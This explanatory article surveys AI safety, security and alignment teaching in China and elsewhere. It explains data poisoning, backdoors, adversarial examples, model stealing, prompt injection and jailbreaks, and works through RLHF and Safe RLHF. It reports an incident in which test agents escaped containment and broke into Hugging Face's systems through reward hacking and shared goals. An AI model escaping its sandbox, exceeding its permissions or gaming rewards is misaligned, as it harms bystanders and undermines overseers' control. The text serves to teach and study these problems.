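# How universities outside the English-speaking world teach AI safety

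## Terms, languages and kinds of course

AI safety is the study and prevention of serious harm from AI systems, whether from accident, misuse or loss of control. It began in the mid-2000s with worries about hypothetical machines far more capable than people, and it widened as ordinary AI products spread. Universities in China, continental Europe, India, Japan, Latin America and elsewhere now teach parts of it, often under other names, such as AI security, alignment, trustworthy AI, responsible AI or ethics. These courses may cover much the same material, but two with the same title may have little in common.

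### What each term covers

Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, warns in a note under its glossary that authors in the field use definitions that are not equivalent. Any fixed definition is therefore partly a choice, and it helps to know what each term does and does not cover.

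"AI safety" has a narrow and a broad sense. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use it only for unintended harm, so a safe system is one that avoids harmful outcomes even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review backed by 29 governments, also includes deliberate misuse. Lecturers may well use both senses at once. The course page of IIT Kharagpur (2026), a public engineering university in India, gives a narrow definition about technical solutions and then a broad one that includes misuse, norms and policy. The topics listed further down the page include one form of misuse, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), but not policy.

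Sources also differ on which systems AI safety covers. The Singapore document deals mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models, and excludes self-driving cars. Lin and colleagues use the self-driving car as a standard example, so a course on testing a car's vision system would count as AI safety by their account but not by the Singapore document's.

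Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. But according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, some people mean alignment with a particular user and others mean alignment with the values of society. A model that helps its user write a scam is aligned in the first sense but not the second. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment is neither equivalent to safety nor part of it. Engineers distinguish system requirements, which describe what a system should do, from safety requirements, which describe the harm it must not cause, and meeting the first does not guarantee meeting the second. Lin and colleagues, like the Kharagpur instructors, still put alignment under safety. This grouping does little harm in a syllabus as long as students don't conclude that a model is safe because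 it is obedient.

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their users from deliberate attack. An attacker may plant bad examples in the training data, copy a model by querying it, or alter an image very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong (an adversarial example). Lin and colleagues use an example from computer networks to explain how security differs from safety. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to catch random errors. The checksum is useless against an intruder who changes the message on purpose, because the intruder can compute a new one to match. To guard against the intruder, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The harm is a corrupted message in both cases, but the tools for preventing it differ, which is a decent reason to teach safety and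 security separately.

Safety and security overlap, however. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) points out that safety often depends on security. For example, a filter against dangerous answers protects nobody once an attacker can switch it off. "AI security" can also mean the effect of advanced AI on national security, which has little to do with protecting a model.

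AI ethics is the study of which uses of AI are right and who should answer for the wrong ones. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), a paper about a course the three teach in Japan, describes it as a matter of "values, norms, and societal implications". The paper distinguishes it from safety education, which it defines as teaching students to recognise common failures, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies. Under this distinction, a student can write a good ethics essay on discriminatory hiring software without planning a test of the software.

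The remaining two terms are broad and have no fixed boundaries. Responsible AI, a common term in India, covers fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and safety in building and using AI. Trustworthy AI is the European term for AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust, as defined in the European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines. Neither definition explicitly mentions loss of control. A lecturer can cover that topic as part of safety or robustness, or leave it out, without changing the course title.

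### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main findings are in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that summarises a longer technical report. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

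A security class would start with how the agents were contained. They could reach an internal service that was connected to the internet and had flaws nobody at OpenAI knew about. Working passwords for Hugging Face accounts were exposed online. The class would analyze these as failures of isolation, access rights and monitoring, and the agents' reasons for attacking would hardly matter to that analysis.

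An alignment class focuses on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's explanation is that they looked for ways to pass the test without doing the task as intended (researchers call this reward hacking), kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, and adopted one another's goals. Stronger containment might have stopped the break-in, but it would have left all of those tendencies in place.

An ethics class would focus on the people in charge, asking who had the authority to stop the tests and what OpenAI owes Hugging Face. OpenAI chose to run the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Its staff had noticed odd behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, written by lawyers, stresses that the harm fell on a bystander.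 *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, places accountability with organisations. Fifteen US state attorneys general wrote in August to demand more details, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) has headings for security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It has no heading for ethics, and incident response is probably the closest.

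The case is also hard to classify if safety and security are divided by intent, as Lin and colleagues propose. The adversaries they have in mind are criminals, states and malicious insiders, but no person intended this attack. It was still a security breach for Hugging Face, while for OpenAI it was unintended harm and so a safety failure. A university that teaches safety and security in separate departments would struggle to decide which one should cover it.

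### How languages divide the field

The division between safety and security looks more natural in English than it is, because English has an everyday word for each. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) makes this point about the British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In Chinese, both names can be translated the same way, because *anquan* (安全) means safety or security depending on context.

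Carnegie Endowment (2024) finds that this ambiguity often makes Chinese discussions of extreme risks unclear. Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives the title of a Chinese think tank's paper as "AI Security White Paper", while the English version of *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses "safety" in the title and both words in the text. Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, use "security and safety", or SS, as the name of a single field. That field includes the use of AI for ordinary workplace safety, such as cameras that spot a worker without a helmet. A Chinese course title that joins AI and *anquan* may therefore leave open whether the course covers the dangers of AI or its use in protecting people.

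Nuclear power is a useful comparison because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to distinguish safety from security in several languages. In English, the IAEA publishes a "Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary" (2022). Spanish has only *seguridad* for both, so the updated title that appears in the IAEA's *Glosario de Seguridad del OIEA* (2018) adds adjectives, with *seguridad tecnológica* for safety and *seguridad física* for security. In French, the IAEA's *Glossaire de sûreté de l'AIEA* (2018) uses *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security, but usage varies. EuroVoc, the European Union's multilingual thesaurus, translates *nuclear safety* as *sécurité nucléaire*. German uses *Sicherheit* for both, and German engineers often borrow the English words to distinguish them.

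Alignment travels more easily. It is a young technical term, and most languages have either translated it literally or borrowed it.

| Language | Safety | Security | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 安全 (*anquan*) | 安全 (*anquan*) | 对齐 (*duiqi*) |
| German | *Sicherheit* | *Sicherheit* | *Alignment*, sometimes *Ausrichtung* |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | *seguridad* | *alineamiento* or *alineación* |
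| Portuguese | *segurança* | *segurança* | *alinhamento* |
| French | *sûreté* or *sécurité* | *sécurité* | *alignement* |
| Japanese | 安全性 (*anzensei*) | セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*) | アライメント (*araimento*) |
| Korean | 안전 (*anjeon*) | 보안 (*boan*) | 정렬 (*jeongnyeol*) |

Some of these words have other meanings. *Jeongnyeol* is also the normal Korean word for sorting in computer science, so a catalogue search for it is likely to return courses on algorithms.

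### Forms of teaching, credit and approval

A required course reaches every student in a programme, including those with no interest in the subject, while an elective reaches only those who choose it. Many students probably encounter AI safety instead as a module lasting a few weeks, within a course on cybersecurity or ethics whose title doesn't mention it. Open online courses admit anyone and usually require little of students. A degree programme, by contrast, is a planned sequence of courses that leads to a qualification. Short intensives compress a course into days or weeks without necessarily reducing the workload. For example, the elective that Phan and colleagues teach runs for seven weeks, in weekly blocks of three and a half hours, and is equivalent to a normal 14-week semester. There are also student-led classes, reading groups and seminar series, many of which carry no credit.

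A credit-bearing course counts towards a degree, and in practice this means that somebody checks the students' work. At Kharagpur, two exams make up 60% of the mark, two programming assignments 25% and randomly checked attendance 15%. Phan and colleagues require an overall mark above 60%. Credit also puts the course on a student's transcript and gives students a reason to finish. It does not guarantee technical depth, since Phan and colleagues' credit-bearing course involves no programming.

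Formal approval matters most for degrees. Wu and colleagues describe the process in China, where the Ministry of Education added AI to its list of undergraduate majors in late 2018, with its own code, and many universities began enrolling students the next year. In January 2024, a national guide to graduate degrees made "Intelligent SS" a branch of safety science and engineering, but there is no undergraduate equivalent. Approval gives a degree a name, an intake of students and some permanence, whereas an elective can disappear when its lecturer changes jobs. Approval is also slow, and Wu and colleagues complain that new disciplines lag behind the technology.

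### What syllabuses can and cannot show

Most of what outsiders can learn about these courses comes from public web pages, which give a lopsided picture. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026), a study of American courses, notes that web searches miss courses that are behind a login, have unpublished materials, use different terms or have pages that search engines do not index. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) combined web searches with appeals to colleagues and still found only 24 syllabuses from 16 institutions, all in the United States. It attributes the small number to paywalls and restricted access.

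If the evidence is that thin in the United States, it is likely to be thinner where the pages are in Chinese, Korean or Portuguese and the searcher types in English. Famous universities are also overrepresented. Phan and colleagues call their scan "illustrative rather than exhaustive", and its university courses come from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, and in Japan from Tokyo, Tsukuba and Kyoto. Failing to find a course at a provincial university is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

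A catalogue entry does not prove that a course ran either, because departments list courses that they offer only in some years or that too few students choose. Details of the teaching itself are better evidence. The Kharagpur page gives a weekly timetable, a room number and a first assignment. The assignment has three successive deadlines, 20 February, 28 February and 3 March 2026, probably because the class asked for more time. Even when a course ran, its syllabus shows only what the instructor planned to teach. It is harder to establish what students learned, and the figures usually come from the people who run the course. In the survey that Phan and colleagues report, 19 of 35 students replied, and they rated their own learning.

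## AI security courses in China

Some Chinese universities teach AI safety as the protection of AI systems from attack. Their courses treat an AI system as a valuable asset, like a bank's database, that someone may try to steal, corrupt or disable. Students learn how such attacks work and how to make them harder to carry out. The courses give little attention to harm that involves no attacker, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal.

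The approach comes from information security, whose three classic aims are confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (only they can change it) and availability (legitimate users can get at it when they need it). In *人工智能系统安全综述* ("A survey of AI system security"), a talk at a security laboratory of the Beijing Institute of Technology, the master's student Wang (王, 2020) explained these aims before turning to the risks of AI.

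### Zhejiang University's AI unit

Zhejiang University teaches AI security as one unit in a course on the Internet of Things (物联网安全), which is otherwise about the sensors, chips and networks of connected devices. *人工智能安全* ("AI security"), by Ji (冀), covers the unit in 109 slides. More than a quarter of them explain machine learning and large models from the beginning, so students need little prior knowledge of AI.

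Students have to know this material for the exam. USSLAB, the laboratory that hosts the course files, lists AI security as one of 13 exam topics in *课程考试考点 2025夏* (2025). In the revision guide *物联网安全复习大纲*, Ji (冀, 2025) says the exam is on 18 June 2025, lasts two hours and allows one sheet of notes.

Ji organises the unit around a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can access and what they want. The running example is a program that reads handwritten digits, and the unit covers three attacks on it. The first is data poisoning, where a dishonest data labeller could mark an 8 as a 6. The second is adversarial examples, where someone could add noise to an 8 so that the program reads a 6. The third is reverse engineering, which includes model stealing, where a user might work out the program's parameters by querying it repeatedly.

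Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Their aims differ too. One attacker wants a particular 8 read as a 5, another wants any wrong answer, and a third wants enough errors to make the program useless. Someone who only wants to copy the model doesn't need to cause any errors. Ji marks the following comparison as important.

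| | Data poisoning | Adversarial examples | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training | After training | After training |
| Aim | Change the output | Change the output | Learn about the model or its data |
| Attacker's knowledge | Any level | Mostly full or partial | Black box |
| What suffers | Integrity and availability | Availability | Confidentiality |

The last row is debatable. Ji defines availability as the model running normally and stably, so a misread digit counts as a loss of availability. It would not count under Wang's definition, which is that legitimate users are not refused service.

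The threat model is useful for teaching because it turns the vague question of whether a model is secure into one that a student can test. A model that is safe from a stranger who can send it ten queries may still be vulnerable to the person who labels its training data. But every exercise starts with an attacker, so a student who has learned only this method has no obvious way to analyze a model that fails without one.

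In one example of a poisoning attack, someone adds a small dot to pictures of a 6 and labels them as 1. The trained model still reads an ordinary 6 correctly but reads any 6 with a dot as a 1. Such a hidden trigger is called a backdoor, and a yellow sticker on a stop sign can work the same way. Ji points out that a company can also plant a backdoor in its own model as a watermark and later use it to check whether a competitor has copied the model.

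To steal a model, an attacker collects its answers to many queries and trains a copy on them. The attacker can also design adversarial examples on the copy and then try them on the original. Ji warns that this doesn't always succeed, and asks the students why. Queries can also expose the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on, so an attacker may be able to tell whether a medical model was trained on a certain patient's record.

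Much of the unit covers physical attacks, which suits a course on connected devices. Lasers aimed at a camera can make a car's software read a red light as green. Sound waves can disturb the motion sensor that a camera uses to steady its picture, and the resulting blur makes the software miss objects or detect ones that aren't there. Ji co-wrote the paper on the sound attack and another on deceiving a car's laser scanner, so the students partly learn their teacher's research.

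The part on large models applies the same scheme to chatbots and adds prompt injection, in which malicious instructions make the model do something its operator doesn't want. This includes jailbreaks, prompt leaks, which reveal the model's hidden instructions, and goal hijacking, which replaces its task, such as by making an English-to-French translation tool produce Chinese. In one demonstration, four chatbots write a plan to destroy humanity after a jailbreak. The example serves only to show that the safeguards failed, though elsewhere it might start a discussion of whether an AI could come to want such a thing. Alignment appears in a single bullet point, as the last stage of training.

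Ji acknowledges that the defences have limits. Removing suspicious examples from the training data can lower accuracy even when nobody has attacked, and a well-informed attacker can make the poisoned examples look ordinary. A provider can make a model harder to steal by hiding its confidence scores, but every answer still reveals some information about the model.

### Adversarial examples in numbers

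Adversarial examples have a precise definition, which Ji teaches in a slightly different notation. Let C be a classifier, x an input that it labels correctly, and d a measure of the distance between two inputs. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

C(x′) ≠ C(x) and d(x′, x) ≤ ε,

where ε is a limit chosen so that a person would hardly notice the change. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label ℓ, the first condition becomes C(x′) = ℓ, with ℓ ≠ C(x).

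A toy classifier for four-pixel images shows why such inputs exist. Suppose a picture of a stop sign has the brightness values (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and one of a speed-limit sign has (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3). Classifier A multiplies the pixels by the weights (2, −3, 1, −2), adds the results, and outputs "stop" if the total is above zero. The stop sign scores 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the speed-limit sign scores −0.4, so the classifier labels both correctly.

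Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. They darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative weights, which turns the stop sign into (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3). The score is now 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the classifier labels the image "speed limit". Every change lowered the score, for a total drop of 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. A real photograph has many thousands of pixels, so much smaller changes can add up to a wrong answer.

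For neural networks, Ji teaches the fast gradient sign method, which follows the same idea:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x)).

J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓJ to determine whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. In the toy case, this gives the changes above.

The best-known defence in the unit is adversarial training, where the model learns from attacked pictures as well as clean ones. Training then minimises a mixture of two losses:

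αJ(θ, x) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x))).

The number α sets how much the clean pictures count. Comparing A with classifier B shows the effect. B uses only the first pixel, multiplying its value by 2 and subtracting 0.8. The losses below use the standard logistic formula, ln(1 + e^(−score)) for the stop sign, with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

| Stop sign | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
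| Score, clean | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score, attacked | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Loss, clean | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Loss, attacked | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Mixed loss | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The speed-limit sign gives the same losses. Ordinary training doesn't favor either classifier, because they do equally well on clean pictures. Adversarial training favors B, which relies on the one pixel that differs clearly between the two signs, so an attacker can change its output less. B is still not safe in general. It fails too if the attacker can change a pixel by more than 0.2, and a sticker that covers part of a sign is a different kind of change.

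### Xi'an Jiaotong University's course and the textbooks

Xi'an Jiaotong University has a full undergraduate course called 人工智能安全与对抗, roughly "AI security and adversarial attack and defence". The public record, Xi'an Jiaotong University's *人工智能安全与对抗* (2025), lists it for spring 2026 under Lin Chenhao, and an earlier record lists it for spring 2025. Neither record has a syllabus, reading list or timetable, so the content mostly has to be inferred. *Duikang* (对抗) means confrontation, and it is also the "adversarial" in the Chinese term for adversarial examples. Xi'an Jiaotong University lists adversarial machine learning and the security of large models among Lin's research fields. The course probably covers much the same attacks as Ji's unit in more depth.

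Three researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have written a textbook with a similar outlook. Jiang, Ma and Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety*, address graduate students in computer science, AI and software engineering. The English edition has 11 chapters:

- Chapters 1 to 3 introduce AI, machine learning and the basics of AI security.
- Chapters 4 and 5 cover attacks on data and the defences against them.
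- Chapters 6 and 7 do the same for adversarial attacks.
- Chapters 8 and 9 do the same for backdoors.
- Chapter 10 is about model extraction, which is another name for model stealing.
- Chapter 11 looks ahead.

The book follows nearly the same order as Ji's unit, except that Ji leaves the defences to the end and adds a part on large models, which have no chapter in the book. Alignment doesn't appear in the chapter titles either. An AbeBooks listing (2024) probably describes the Chinese edition, a 304-page paperback from March 2024, although it omits the title and authors.

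No public evidence shows that either course uses the book. Ji cites research papers throughout and ends with a list of websites and a video. Other Chinese books might serve as well. QQ阅读's e-book *人工智能安全(精装版)* ("AI security") cites a 2020 book of the same name by Fang Binxing.

### A proposal for three new disciplines

The most ambitious plan comes from Wu and colleagues, who work outside computer science, at Central South University's School of Resources and Safety Engineering in Changsha. They propose three new disciplines that join AI with "security and safety", and use the example of a car with onboard AI to explain how the work would be divided.

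Graduates in "Intelligent System Security and Safety" would make the car's AI reliable and resistant to attempts to deceive its sensors. Their core courses would include adversarial machine learning, privacy computing and AI chip security. "Security and Safety Intelligence Engineering" is about using AI to prevent accidents and other harm. Its graduates would choose and maintain suitable AI for the car, after courses on subjects such as anomaly detection and automated emergency response. Graduates in "Intelligent Domain Risk Governance" would write the standards and the insurance terms for failures. Their courses would include AI ethics, algorithm auditing and crisis communication.

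The first discipline that Wu and colleagues propose would cover much more than protection from attack. They argue that information security mainly defends against outside threats, while this discipline would concentrate on dangers inside the system, such as design defects, biased data and unexplainable decisions. They also list AI that evolves out of control among the risks, but none of the core courses they suggest has that problem in its title.

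The proposal presents the three disciplines as a blueprint and leaves the detailed curriculum to each university. It warns of difficulties, partly because methods for proving that ordinary software works don't carry over well to machine learning, and partly because the plan requires departments to cooperate. Two of the three disciplines would draw mainly on specialists in occupational safety, the authors' own field, so the plan would also create work for that field. The proposal is evidence of what some Chinese academics want to teach, but no student has taken these degrees yet.

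### Does the word *anquan* explain the focus on attack?

A tempting explanation for the focus on attack is linguistic. It can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.
2. In Chinese computing, the word already stands for security, as in 网络安全 (network security) and 信息安全 (information security).
3. People decide what belongs in a new field partly by its name.
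4. Therefore, lecturers who set out to teach AI *anquan* fill the course with attacks and defences.

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In computing it plausibly means "security", but Chinese academics don't consistently translate it that way even there. One university's syllabus for *信息安全*, a course on viruses, firewalls and hackers, has the English title "Information Safety". The Fudan book has "Safety" on its cover and "Security" in its chapter titles, and a bookseller lists the same ISBN as *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Security* (Wu, Jiang and Ma, 2026). Readers can therefore infer very little about the content from the choice of English word.

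The weakest step in the argument is the one from the name to the content. Because *anquan* covers both safety and security, it should make it easy to teach both, and some Chinese authors do use it for both. *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), the introduction to a special issue of a Chinese computing journal on large models and *anquan*, discusses jailbreaks, false answers, value alignment and the possibility that AI destroys humanity. It even notes that research on large models pays little attention to backdoors and other traditional security problems. Wu and colleagues use the same word for accident prevention and social risks, and Peking University has a course on alignment. So the word permits a broader course. A little evidence supports the argument, since the journal's introduction puts alignment under "protection", next to filters that block harmful questions and answers.

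The rival explanation is that cybersecurity departments already had the lecturers and the course slots. Ji's AI unit is part of an existing security course. The same laboratory's *Wireless Networks Security and Privacy* (2026) schedules a lecture on AI security for 8 October, right after one on information security. Lin works in a school of cyber science and engineering, and Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Teaching Information* shows that he also teaches network security and data security. Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology started its information security degree in 2017, and the degree's training plan, *信息安全专业人才培养方案*, now lists AI security among its specialities.

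This explanation also accounts for Central South, where safety engineers use the same word and include accidents and risk management in their curriculum. It fits the evidence better than the linguistic explanation, but the evidence is only a handful of courses, mostly from security departments, which would be expected to focus on attacks. The departments also may not have had all the expertise beforehand. Lin was a computer vision researcher at SenseTime, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University, and adversarial examples belong as much to computer vision as to cybersecurity.

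German and Spanish also use a single word for both safety and security. If having one word were enough to produce the focus on attack, AI courses with *Sicherheit* or *seguridad* in their titles should show it too. If they don't, something else must contribute to that focus in China. The comparison would still be imperfect, since speakers of all three languages can distinguish the two meanings when they need to. Chinese engineers, for example, call the prevention of dangerous malfunctions 功能安全 (functional safety). English has two words, and the British government still moved from "safety" to "security" when it renamed its AI institute.

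The word *anquan* may still have a smaller effect, on which department gets the course. A Chinese dean deciding where to put a new course on AI *anquan* will probably think of the school of cyberspace security (网络空间安全学院), which has the same word in its name. The lecturers there would then teach what they know. Checking this would require asking the people who approved the courses, because the public records don't show why each course was assigned to its department.

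## Alignment courses in China

A few universities in China teach alignment under its own name. Students learn how developers get a model to do what people want and how to check that it does, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Some of the content overlaps with the security courses.

### Peking University's course and the Tong class

Yaodong Yang and Yixin Zhu teach "Large Language Models and Alignment" at Peking University. Zhu's web page *Teaching* lists it as an autumn course for graduate students and older undergraduates, cross-listed at Tsinghua University. The page describes the content in one line, "Theory, algorithm, and hardware on LLM, accelerated computing, and more". That line doesn't mention alignment, so the topic could take up most of the term or one lecture. Zhu's page for the course, *Large Language Models and Alignment*, adds only three course codes.

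It is unclear whether the course ran in 2025 or 2026. Zhu's entry for it dates from August 2024, and Zhu has newer entries for several other courses, though not all. The course is missing from the first page of the autumn 2025 timetable for Yuanpei College, an interdisciplinary undergraduate college. That page shows 15 courses. Its absence is weak evidence that the course didn't run, because the first page for autumn 2024 doesn't include it either, and that term began just after the date on Zhu's entry. Later pages or another department's timetable may list it. The college's spring 2026 timetable lists Yang as teaching a three-credit course on multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs interact.

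The alignment course is probably cross-listed because of the Tong class (通班), an experimental undergraduate programme in general AI. Peking and Tsinghua each set up a Tong class in 2021 and put the computer vision researcher Song-Chun Zhu in charge of both, according to Peking University's *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*. Peking's class belongs to Yuanpei College, and the alignment course is numbered in the same series as the college's other AI courses. Yixin Zhu reserves one of his courses for Tong class students but mentions no such restriction for the alignment course.

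Alignment doesn't seem to be a core subject of the programme. An early prospectus for the Tong class, from about 2021, lists six core areas: vision, language, cognition, robotics, machine learning and multi-agent systems. It also lists courses on AI ethics and governance and on AI and philosophy, but none on alignment, which is unsurprising because it predates ChatGPT. The research course that Zhu runs for Tong class students is stronger evidence because it is more recent, with dates that fit autumn 2026. None of its eight modules is about alignment, and ethics shares the opening session with academic writing and course logistics. Yang teaches the module on multi-agent systems and also supervises final projects, so a student who wants to work on alignment may still get the chance.

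Peking University's list of funded graduate courses for 2025 includes one on AI ethics in the philosophy department, under Sebastian Sunday Grève.

### The framework of Yang's group

Without a syllabus, the best guide to the Peking course is its teachers' research. Yang's group led a long review of the field, *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which divides alignment into four objectives:

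- Robustness means that the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack.
- Interpretability means that people can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- Controllability means that people can direct, correct and stop it.
- Ethicality means that it respects the norms and values of society.

Peking University International S&T Innovation Center's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* lists the RICE principles (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality) among the team's achievements. It also lists the standard that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, although researchers at the American company Anthropic had proposed that standard in 2021.

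RICE covers more than alignment with the intentions of designers or users, since a model that writes scams on request does what the user intends but fails on ethicality. Robustness includes resistance to the adversarial examples and backdoors that students study in security courses. Interpretability is arguably a way to check alignment rather than a part of it, since people might understand a model perfectly and find that it has the wrong goal.

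The objectives can also conflict. If a company ordered its AI agent to delete the records of a fraud, a fully controllable agent would do it, while an ethical one would refuse. Which objective should come first depends partly on how far people trust the agent's judgement compared with its owner's.

The review also describes alignment as a cycle with two halves. Forward alignment is the training meant to make a system aligned, including learning from human feedback and learning to handle situations that differ from the training data. Backward alignment covers checks on the trained system, such as safety tests and studies of its internal workings, as well as the rules that governments and companies set. The results of the checks then shape the next round of training.

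For example, a company might train a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, using nurses' opinions of its answers. Testers then discover that the chatbot gives in when a user insists on the wrong dose. The company collects new examples in which the nurses prefer a polite correction, trains the chatbot again and repeats the test. A regulator might make that test compulsory for all medical chatbots. This cycle can only fix failures that somebody detects, so a student who learned only the training methods would miss half of the subject.

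### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method of forward alignment, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers could instead write good answers for the model to imitate, but this doesn't show it what to avoid. People also often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

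The developers first show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have the rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. With equal rewards, the probability is 0.5. With rewards of 2 and 1, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A difference of 3 raises it to about 0.95.

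The reward model's scores start as poor guesses. Training adjusts them to make people's actual choices more probable, by reducing the loss −ln P(the choice made). Suppose the scores are 2 for A and 1 for B. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores need little correction. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's.

The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If they did only this, the chatbot would exploit the reward model's mistakes. For instance, people may slightly prefer long or flattering answers, so the chatbot could learn to give everyone long, flattering ones. This is reward hacking, as in the Hugging Face incident.

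To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. The chatbot maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is an answer, E[r(y)] is the average reward, π₀ gives the original model's probability of each answer, and π gives the new model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The developers choose β, which sets the price of moving. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to

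π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the original model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and their rewards are again 2 and 1.

| β | Share of A after training | Share of B after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 78% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

With a β of 10, training hardly changes anything. With a β of 0.1, the chatbot gives A almost every time, which is good if A really is better and bad if the reward model has overrated it. The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model, but it also slows down real improvements.

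RLHF can also reward answers that people approve of because they haven't noticed the mistakes in them, and no choice of β solves this problem. It gets worse as models take on work that few people can check. Researchers call methods of supervising such work "scalable oversight".

### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, a rater often has to combine two judgements in one choice. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products to mix to clear a blocked drain, and one answer gives a mixture that works but releases toxic fumes. The rater has to decide privately how much danger to accept for a useful answer. Another rater may decide differently, and the developers see only which answers they chose.

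The reward can't show that an answer is unacceptable either. Only differences between rewards affect the probability, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same probability as rewards of 102 and 101. Two dangerous answers can therefore get the same rewards as two harmless ones.

Yang's group developed Safe RLHF to separate the two judgements. Raters say which answer is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful, and they also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The group's BeaverTails dataset contains labels of this kind. The developers train a reward model R on the judgements of helpfulness and a cost model C on those of harm. C is above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones, which gives it the fixed point that rewards lack. The chatbot then has to

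maximise E[R(y)] subject to E[C(y)] ≤ d,

where d is the highest average harm that the developers accept.

Suppose the chatbot has three possible answers to the question about the drain. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores the penalty for drift.

| Answer | Reward R | Cost C |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic mixture | 3 | 2 |
| Safe method | 2 | −0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | −1 |

Without a limit, the chatbot would always recommend the toxic mixture. If the limit d is zero, always recommending the safe method meets it easily and gives an average reward of 2. Recommending the toxic mixture 20% of the time raises the average reward to 2.2. The average cost is then 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, which is just within the limit.

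So a limit on expected harm still allows harmful answers. Here the chatbot reaches the limit by endangering one user in five, and the safe answers it gives the other four don't help that person. The developers could set d at −0.5, which would make recommending the safe method every time the best policy. But to choose such a limit well, they need to know what kinds of harm are included in the average.

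Training combines the two scores into R − λC and adjusts the weight λ, raising it while average harm is above the limit and lowering it when harm is below. In the example, λ settles at 0.4, where the toxic mixture and the safe method both score 2.2. Developers therefore don't have to guess in advance how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth, but they still have to choose the limit. The cost model is also trained on human labels, so it can miss dangers that the raters missed.

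### Courses in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Hong Kong

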